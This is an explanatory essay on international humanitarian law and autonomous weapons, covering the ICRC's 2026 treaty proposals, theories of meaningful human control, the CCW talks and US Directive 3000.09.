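# Human control over AI weapons and the humanitarian values of war

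## Humanitarian law, autonomous weapons and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies or selects targets and attacks them without further human action once a person has activated it. Simple versions have long existed, including landmines and the guns that have defended warships against incoming missiles since the 1970s. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) now allow engineers to build such weapons for many more kinds of target, including people. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations to discuss limits. They disagree about whether a human must decide when a weapon uses force, and about what would justify that requirement.

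### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces IHL's treaty basis to two conferences. In 1864 states meeting in Geneva agreed to protect wounded enemy soldiers and the people treating them. Four years later, in St Petersburg, they banned certain projectiles and declared that the "only legitimate object" of war was to weaken the enemy's military forces, so they recognised no legitimate purpose in causing suffering beyond what that required.

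Most of the modern rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets international humanitarian law (IHL), explains how these rules apply to new weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The paper focuses on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar at the edge of a village.

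Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The radar clearly qualifies because it is military by nature, like a tank or a warship. A truck parked beside it is harder to judge. If the army has requisitioned it from a farmer to carry soldiers to the front, it is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Once the farmer has it back, it is a civilian object again, though it looks the same. The radar's crew are lawful targets too, until they surrender or are too badly hurt to defend themselves.

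Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. A commander planning to strike a radar therefore has to estimate who is in the nearby houses and what else the blast will do. If a clinic draws its power from a line next to the radar, the loss of that power counts as well, provided the commander could reasonably foresee it. The commander has to weigh all this harm against the value of destroying the radar, and no formula converts one into the other. That value also depends on the wider campaign. It may be high on the night before an air raid and very low once headquarters has called the raid off.

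Precautions are the feasible steps that a commander must take to get those judgements right and keep the harm down. Someone has to verify the target. The commander has to choose the weapon and time of attack that endanger the fewest civilians. If hitting a different radar in an empty field would bring a similar advantage, the commander must choose that one. The villagers should get a warning unless circumstances rule it out, as they might here, since the crew could drive the radar away. The duty continues after the order. If a bus full of villagers stops beside the radar, the commander must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

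The commander could instead use an autonomous weapon for the same job, such as Israel's Harpy NG. This is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and it can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins when the weapon is activated or when it selects a target. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the assessments. On this view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration, which keep the number of possible outcomes small.

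### The Martens Clause

The diplomats who met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the laws of land warfare knew that their treaty did not cover every case. Fyodor Martens, a Russian jurist and delegate, drafted a sentence for the preamble to deal with the gaps. It provides that, until states issue a more complete code, populations and belligerents in cases the written rules do not cover "remain under the protection and empire of the principles of international law". The clause derives those principles from "usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

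Martens proposed the clause as a compromise over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, not as a rule about weapons. The great powers regarded these civilians as unlawful fighters whom an army could execute on capture, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The compromise let the conference move on. Lawyers now treat the clause as generally applicable, as the ICRC's *Martens Clause* notes, and states have repeated it in later treaties. According to a guide by Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, Additional Protocol I moved it from the preamble into the first article and changed the wording to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers still dispute whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself.

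### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The ICRC's definition is similar but also describes the mechanism. Sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the measurements match a generalised "target profile" that people set beforehand. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

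In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard" view and observe that the US military shares it with Human Rights Watch, one of the sharpest critics of such weapons. The view is very broad. It covers mines and decades-old missile defences, because a weapon can qualify without AI and even if it is purely mechanical. A narrower, "demanding" view counts only far more capable machines as autonomous. British military doctrine of 2017 required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the UK to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition appears to serve a political aim and leaves out most of what people are arguing about. The UK has since softened its definition.

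On the standard view, autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in that they select their own targets. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls target selection the definitional core of an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense. It may fly itself for hours, but a person watching its video feed chooses what to hit. Navigating by itself, or staying locked on to a target that a person has already picked, does not make a weapon autonomous.

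Decision-support systems sift surveillance data and propose or rank targets for a human who formally decides. Because they do not fire weapons, the definitions of autonomous weapons exclude them, and the ICRC lists them as a separate concern. In practice, however, a person who approves a long list of machine-generated targets may contribute little more than the person who launches a Harpy, so a rule that covers only autonomous weapons could miss much of AI's role in targeting.

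According to the ICRC, militaries as of October 2025 generally used autonomous weapons only against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They used most of them where no civilians were present, and an operator supervised almost all of them in real time. Mines were the major exception and had terrible results for civilians. The ICRC also noted that militaries were widening the range of targets and situations for which they used autonomous weapons.

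### In, on and out of the loop

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch set out three labels for degrees of human control that are still in use. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it can attack on its own while a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it attacks with no human involvement at that stage.

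The labels describe only a person's position at the moment of firing, and leave out what the person knows, and when and how carefully anyone decided. An operator who has twenty seconds to approve a building that a program has suggested as a target is "in the loop", and so is an officer who has studied the same building for two days. A ship's missile-defence gun has a supervisor "on the loop", but the supervisor has hardly any time to object when a missile is a few seconds away. The more important decision comes earlier, when the captain switches the gun to automatic in that stretch of sea.

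An out-of-the-loop weapon can reflect more human judgement than an in-the-loop one. For example, a weapon might respond only to the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine. A navy that releases it for an hour, in waters it has watched for weeks, has a fairly good idea of what it will hit. If the navy releases the same weapon for a month in a busy strait, the weapon is still classed as out of the loop, but the navy knows very little about what it will hit.

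Diplomats have begun to ask directly when people must exercise control over a weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the UN talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement and control beforehand.

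### How the subject reached the United Nations

Philosophers and computer scientists were writing about the ethics of autonomous weapons by the mid-2000s, and in 2009 several of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The subject became a matter of policy in November 2012. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban, and within days the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive banned no weapons outright but required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

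In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The same year Article 36, a small British organisation, began circulating papers arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. (The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.) The phrase caught on, even with governments that had no interest in a ban. People can understand it without technical knowledge, and it avoids the dispute over what autonomy is. It also doesn't specify how much control is enough, which helped it spread but has made it hard to turn into law.

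Meaningful human control means, roughly, that people keep enough understanding of a weapon's use, and enough influence over it, to be the ones who really decide. Human judgement, the American term, means a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and right, which may come well before launch. A government can accept human judgement but reject meaningful human control, and states remain divided over which term to use.

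States debate these arguments under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its member states agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014 and was followed by two more. In 2016 the states set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles confirming that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote, passed its first resolution on the subject that December.

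The CCW's 128 states decide such matters by consensus rather than by vote, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. The group's mandate, reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, applies the same rule to its work and its report. Consensus means that a text passes if no state objects, so a single government can stop a proposal that all the others support. Objecting to a single word is usually enough. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) recounts that in November 2026 Russia would not accept "negotiate", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The advantage of the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks. A treaty without them would mainly bind states that have no such weapons.

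### An assumption nobody had to state

The older rules assume a human attacker but seldom state this. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. It does not specify who or what does the recognising, because in 1977 there was no need to. Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reads this as a reference to human beings, but the drafters had no non-human decision-makers to exclude.

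Machines that select targets raise the question of why the old texts assumed that people would make these decisions. The reason may have been that only people could tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one. In that case, a machine that did so more reliably would serve the same purpose. The assumption may instead have reflected a belief that a person should answer for each decision to kill and should be able to hold back. Something would then be missing even if the machine made fewer mistakes. The texts are compatible with both readings, and the choice between them affects whether norms about human judgement, meaning shared standards of proper conduct inside or outside the law, can last as military AI improves.

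There are four positions on this question. The ICRC, many states and the campaigners regard human control as an old humanitarian value that new technology has made it necessary to state explicitly, and they want a treaty to protect it. The United States and some other military powers answer that existing law already governs these weapons, so any reference to human judgement should restate that law without adding to it. Some roboticists and philosophers see human control as a way to spare civilians, which better machines could one day replace. Some scholars of international relations argue that armed forces are already deciding how much human control is acceptable through the weapons and software they use, and that this standard is falling while diplomats negotiate.

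## The case for a binding rule of human control

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want states to negotiate a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and strictly limits the rest. More than 120 states have called for one, according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog. Caribbean, Latin American and West African governments have issued joint declarations in favour. The ICRC has asked for new rules since 2021, and in 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General urged states to agree on them by 2026.

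In its main legal paper, which leaves ethical objections aside, the ICRC argues that attackers already have duties that certain weapons make impossible to fulfil, and that states should put this in writing before those weapons spread. Supporters of a binding rule need not oppose AI, or even autonomy in weapons. The ICRC, for example, would let navies keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

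### Why an attacker must be able to foresee the attack

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey IHL only through the people who act for them. A commander may let a machine measure a distance or match a radar signal, but deciding whether the detected object is a military objective is a legal judgement, which the ICRC holds that a person must make and answer for. Few governments would dispute that humans remain responsible, but they disagree about what that judgement involves.

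The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for himself, he is still a civilian and nobody may attack him. If he is taking them for the enemy, he is participating directly in the fighting and is a lawful target while he does so. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. Surrender isn't much easier to recognise. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A sensor could confuse a soldier who is laying down his rifle and raising his hands with one who is about to shoot. A wounded man may crawl towards the enemy's lines to find a doctor rather than to attack.

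Human soldiers also get such cases wrong, but a soldier on the scene can look again, shout a warning or wait. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to settle these questions in advance for every possible strike, without knowing who or what will trigger it. This may be manageable for a weapon that targets warships in empty sea. It is much harder for one that targets people, because their legal status can change within seconds.

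A user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot make the judgements that the law requires. The ICRC concludes that states should ban such weapons, and compares using them to firing blind. Its examples of weapons that are unpredictable by design include systems that keep learning after launch and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody programmed. A commander can also use a more predictable weapon unlawfully. A weapon designed to hit a certain type of troop carrier may be acceptable on a front line that civilians have left, but the attack would be indiscriminate if the commander could expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

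A commander cannot use the machine's speed as an excuse for failing to stop it. If another available weapon would let someone warn the residents or call off the strike, the duty of precautions may require the commander to use it instead.

Engineers who try to make a weapon both predictable and able to tell fighters from civilians tend to find that improving one makes the other harder. A simple heat sensor is predictable but can't tell fighters from civilians. A system trained on millions of images might be better at reading a scene, but its users will find it harder to predict or explain what it does. The ICRC lists machine learning among the likely sources of unpredictable effects.

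This dilemma may not last. If years of realistic trials showed that a machine almost never attacked a civilian or a surrendering soldier, its user could be fairly confident that any strike would be lawful without knowing whom it would hit. The argument from foresight would then be much weaker, at least against that machine. Other objections do not depend on how accurate the machine is. The ICRC could still reply that the law requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful. Others would add that leaving the decision to a machine offends human dignity, or that nobody could fairly be blamed for its mistakes.

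### The ICRC's proposal of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the GGE had a draft report listing possible elements of a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these elements a strong enough basis to open negotiations and urged states to keep the draft ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also identified two serious omissions and proposed wording to fix both.

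The ICRC's first addition would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because the ICRC considers a mine to be a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The clause would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person, such as a drone that searches for the heat of a human body or for a particular face. Because the ban extends to weapons "designed or used" in this way, an army could not buy an anti-vehicle weapon and then set it to look for people.

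Under this clause, a weapon's legality depends on what triggers it, not on who dies. An autonomous weapon that recognises tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have people inside. States have drawn similar lines before. The 1997 mine treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers against equipment. The distinction also has a practical basis. A tank is still a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier who has just fainted has become a protected person and may look much as he did a moment before.

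The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. Used in large numbers, weapons that could not recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC also considers the risk that police forces, criminals and armed groups might acquire these weapons for use outside war. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that the weapons threaten the rights to life and peaceful assembly, among others. These concerns about use outside war would remain even if the technology improved considerably, because a government that wants to kill its critics could also use a weapon that reliably identifies its targets.

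The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under IHL, an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. Each can quickly lose that status.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose that an army borrows a city bus at dawn to take soldiers to the front. The enemy learns of this and activates a loitering weapon that will search the road for buses of that shape. The soldiers get off at nine, the driver is back on the usual route with forty commuters at ten, and the weapon finds the bus at eleven. The bus still matches the profile and the sensors have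 worked perfectly, but they do not measure what people are using the bus for. A pilot or a drone operator might make the same mistake, but would have some chance of noticing that the passengers were civilians.

A tank, unlike a bus used to carry troops, does not return to civilian use. It is also easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a weapon looking for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, while one looking for army trucks could easily hit similar trucks full of refugees. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower, and a stronger claim would be wrong, because a radar can stand beside a clinic and the crew of a disabled tank may be climbing out to surrender.

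For this reason the ICRC wants a treaty to also limit how long an autonomous weapon stays active, how large an area it searches and how many times it can strike. The treaty would allow armies to use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

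This limit would have a drawback for armies. In many wars, fighters travel in pickup trucks and store their ammunition in ordinary buildings. Under the proposal, an army could still attack these objects, but only with a weapon that a person aims at them. The ICRC acknowledges that the rules would go beyond existing law, and says it does not want a text that "merely" restates it. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 included the limit to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not.

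### What control has to consist of

The ICRC's limits describe the conditions under which a person might be in control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define control itself in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to machines and arrived at two conditions for control.

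They call the first one tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so it holds fire when there is good reason to. They count the operators, their orders and their training as part of the system, along with the device.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one of the people who designed, ordered or operated the system understands what it can do and what its use may lead to. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account.

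Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. If an operator approves a target without knowing what it is, the reasons for and against the attack have no effect on what happens.

An anti-radar loitering weapon like the Harpy responds quite well to one important reason for attacking, because a radar that is transmitting is probably in use. But it cannot detect reasons not to attack. If a school bus stops next to the radar, or headquarters cancels the air raid that made the radar worth destroying, the signal stays the same and the weapon dives. A data link would allow an operator to call the weapon off. Without one, the commander can release it for only an hour over empty desert, where a school bus is very unlikely to appear. The ICRC's limits on area and duration serve the same purpose by keeping the weapon in places where the facts it cannot detect are unlikely to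 change.

Tracing is about what people know. Suppose that the night before the mission, a contractor updates the list of signals that the weapon will attack, and nobody tells the unit that some civilian airport radars now nearly match it. The officer who launches the weapon knows the area but not the list, and the contractor, who understands the list, doesn't know where the weapon will fly. If it destroys an airport radar, both will have done their jobs as usual, and perhaps nobody will have understood enough to be in control.

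In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini say they think no single standard fits every weapon, but that humans must always perform certain functions. Someone must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, there must be a person whom a criminal court could hold responsible, and a moral agent must make the decisions about people's lives. They describe how much control a person has using a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed. The right-hand column applies the scale to the anti-radar weapon.

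| Level | Who does what | The anti-radar weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An officer finds a radar on reconnaissance images and sends the weapon to it |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The weapon reports three radars and an operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The weapon reports one radar and waits for permission |
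| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | The weapon announces its dive and an operator has ten seconds to stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without human involvement | The weapon dives on the first signal that matches |

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the strictest levels of human control to apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave in battle. States could allow a lower level for particular weapons and uses only by listing them in an international agreement, and the burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted less control. A ship's defence against missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, since no crew could choose between incoming missiles one by one.

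The Harpy, which operates at level 5, would be unlawful under this default until states agreed on an exception. Over empty desert, though, it could satisfy both tracking and tracing, and the ICRC's rules would probably allow it there too, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. At level 3, by contrast, the operator who gives permission may see only a dot on a map. This would still count as a fair amount of human control on the scale, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find very little.

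Their account seems closer to what people mean by being in control. The scale is easier to put in a treaty, because an inspector could often tell which level a weapon uses from its design and operating manual. Checking whether a system responds to moral reasons would take far more testing, and much argument about which reasons count. The ICRC's proposal falls between the two. It regulates things outsiders can describe, such as the type of target, while aiming at the kind of understanding the philosophers have in mind.

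### Defending humanity in a technological revolution

Supporters of a treaty usually present it as a way to keep control that people already have. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric spoke to UN delegates in May 2025 under the title *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). On 12 November 2026 she called on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines" (ICRC, 2026). Twelve days later, at a UN Security Council debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change, she demanded that no weapon, technology or method of war put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

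She and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had made the same argument in a joint appeal in August. "The fundamental concerns remain unchanged, but the risks have intensified," they wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They described the autonomous targeting of humans as a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing. On this view, new technology has not changed the underlying values. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* repeats a line about "nuclear giants and ethical infants" that the American general Omar Bradley used in 1948, three years after the first atomic bombs.

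Pope Leo XIV has made the most explicit comparison with an earlier upheaval. He chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching) dealt with workers' conditions in the industrial revolution. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes him as saying that the Church now faces "another industrial revolution", in which AI poses new challenges for "human dignity, justice, and labor". He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* and released it on 25 May 2026.

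The encyclical addresses war among other subjects, and at its presentation the Pope said that AI is "dramatically changing how war is waged" (The Catholic Herald, 2026). JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning about autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". Owuamanam reports the Pope's reasoning that handing decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which anyone could justify a war. The encyclical calls for people to "disarm" AI, which means freeing it from armed competition and returning it to human purposes. It holds that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who design, fund and use it, but it does not describe technology as evil.

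The comparison with industrialisation fits the case for a treaty in one respect. Leo XIII argued that workers in mechanised factories still had claims on their employers, including a wage they could live on, but he did not ask the owners to give up their machines. The ICRC likewise accepts that armies will use AI, but insists that they have duties when they do.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Governments could pass factory laws and send inspectors to enforce them, and even that took decades. No government has authority over the armies of the great powers. The industrial age also probably did more than preserve old values, since much of what workers won, such as the legal right to form a union, was new in many countries. Owuamanam reports that the Pope himself thinks the means of warfare have changed so much that the just-war tradition must be rethought, which goes further than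 restating it.

Owuamanam draws a darker lesson from the same period. In 1893 British colonial forces used the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, against Ndebele soldiers with spears and shields in what is now Zimbabwe. He writes that the technology led to massacres and helped sustain colonial rule rather than making the battles cleaner. He expects autonomous weapons to be used in a similar way on people who cannot build them or defend themselves against them. The powerful would not keep their lead for long either, since armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty. These concerns help explain why so many African, Caribbean and Latin American governments want a treaty. But the argument is weaker when applied to autonomy in particular, because remotely piloted drones also let rich states kill without risking their own soldiers, and the proposed rules would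 not cover those drones.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to bind anyone?

Critics of the campaign often object that a state could not tell whether it was complying with a duty of "meaningful" control. One government might think a ten-second veto is enough, while another might want an officer to study each target for an hour, and both could sign the same treaty without changing what they do.

IHL already relies on imprecise terms. Commanders must avoid "excessive" civilian harm and take "feasible" precautions, and no treaty sets a numerical threshold for either. Lawyers can work with these words because military manuals, court judgments and decades of practice have clarified their meaning. A new term would have no such history at first, so the comparison is limited.

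A better reply is that the treaty need not rely on the word. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued in November, has "meaningful human control" in its headline, but neither of the clauses the ICRC proposed in August contains the phrase. One depends on whether a person can set the weapon off, and the other on whether the target is military by nature. A government lawyer could determine both for most existing weapons in an afternoon.

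Treaties can be even more exact. In 1907, states agreed that a drifting sea mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The 1996 rules on landmines require at least nine in ten mines of certain types to destroy themselves within thirty days. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and can disable itself.

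Without a treaty, states disagree about what existing IHL requires of autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that agreed rules would give designers and soldiers more certainty. A company developing a loitering weapon today has to guess which interpretation its customers' lawyers will adopt.

Even so, the objection has some force against parts of the ICRC's programme. The ICRC wants users to understand a weapon's effects "sufficiently" and to supervise it "to the maximum extent feasible", but it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A general figure would make little sense, because an hour over the open ocean is very different from an hour over a market town. Some targets are also borderline cases. A weapon with a target profile that matches motorcycles will nearly always strike a person too, and lawyers could disagree about whether a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun is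 military by nature or only by use.

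## The case that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye agree with the ICRC that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and they accept that people remain responsible for using them, but they see no need for a treaty. In their view, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already protect the values that campaigners want to defend, and a commander who fulfils those duties has complied with the law, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

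### Lawful effects, whatever the weapon

IHL's main duties fall on states and the people who fight for them, so an army that uses an AI weapon has the same obligations as one that sends soldiers. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the principles of humanitarian law apply to all weapons, including future ones. Governments never wrote a treaty on how guided missiles must distinguish soldiers from civilians, because whoever fired them already had that duty.

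Those obligations concern the target, the expected harm and the care taken beforehand. No article of Additional Protocol I specifies how closely a person must supervise a weapon in flight. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates twenty kilometres away and never see what they hit. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and a homing torpedo steers itself to a ship. Lawyers ask whether the person who ordered the attack had good reason, at the time, to expect a lawful result. They do not regard these weapons as unlawful merely because nobody is watching at the moment of impact.

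People can exercise that judgement long before impact. The engineers of an anti-radar loitering weapon like the Harpy decide which signals it will attack, and can leave out those of civilian airports. If testers find that it sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a military one, the manual can forbid its use near weather stations. A planner then chooses an area without any, and the commander checks the latest intelligence before launching. By then several people have thought about the attack, with far more time than a pilot under fire would have had.

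The ICRC accepts much of this, and it too holds that the legal assessment is made when a weapon is activated. But it wants a treaty to set general limits on targets, area and duration, whereas American officials would let commanders set those limits according to the mission and the weapon.

Defenders of existing law also worry that a treaty would ban lawful weapons. Suppose civilians left a front-line road two years ago and only army supply trucks now use it. Existing law allows a commander to bomb those trucks. Under the ICRC's proposal, however, an autonomous weapon could not search for them, because a truck is not a military objective by nature. A strict rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present might also stop a city from setting its air defences to fire automatically during a drone raid. Drafters could write exceptions for both cases, but only if they anticipated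 them. A ban could also conflict with the duty of precautions, which might oblige a commander to choose an autonomous weapon if it proved the most accurate one available, as some supporters of these weapons predict.

American delegates also argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against enemies who follow none, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the Lieber Institute's account of the US position in Geneva. This argument is weaker than the others because it would count against almost any limit on weapons, including limits the United States has accepted.

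### What the American directive requires

The United States sets out its view in a detailed public policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the central phrase of the 2012 version, calling for weapons whose users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The directive does not make "human control" its standard, and American diplomats reject the term in Geneva. This is partly because many people take control to mean steering the weapon or approving each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the directive requires neither. It calls for people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone might study the area and decide to launch the weapon, which could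 then operate alone.

The Americans also argue that control can exist without judgement. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US delegation imagined an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon but approved its recommended strikes by reflex, exercising hardly any judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, but they would say that the operator lacked real control too. The dispute is therefore partly about vocabulary and partly about how much judgement to require, which the word "appropriate" leaves open. The Lieber Institute's article gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city.

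Suppose the US Army wanted to develop a weapon like the Harpy. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. "Enemy radars" is too general to count, as is a model of tank, so the weapon would be autonomous. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development began: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

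These officials must verify that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. These limits resemble the ICRC's limits on area and duration, except that the commander sets them. Lawyers do a preliminary review at the same stage.

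Before the army can field the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman examine it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check that the weapon has been tested realistically, including against enemy interference, that its operators are trained, and that the legal review is complete. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or the army wants to use the weapon against a different kind of target, it may need both approvals again.

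Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that these systems fire only at equipment. Because every exemption for autonomous weapons is limited to equipment, one that attacks people needs senior approval unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for "urgent military need".

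Like the 2012 version, the directive does not ban any weapon outright, as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense. It also does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or any autonomous system that is not itself a weapon, so it may not apply to a program that ranks targets for an officer. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

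### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text appears to be still in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the most recent version. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum gives few instructions about the content, except that it must respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster. That policy calls for AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The US government therefore wants something like human control as an engineering requirement, although its diplomats reject "human control" as a legal standard.

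The pressure for speed began in January, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared in a strategy memo that "speed wins", as Basumallik and colleagues recount. The same month, the department decided that AI suppliers must let it put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The department was applying the argument that existing law is enough to a purchase contract, reasoning that a supplier should not forbid what the law allows.

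Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations. The command could send many more weapons through the review, or create more pressure to waive it.

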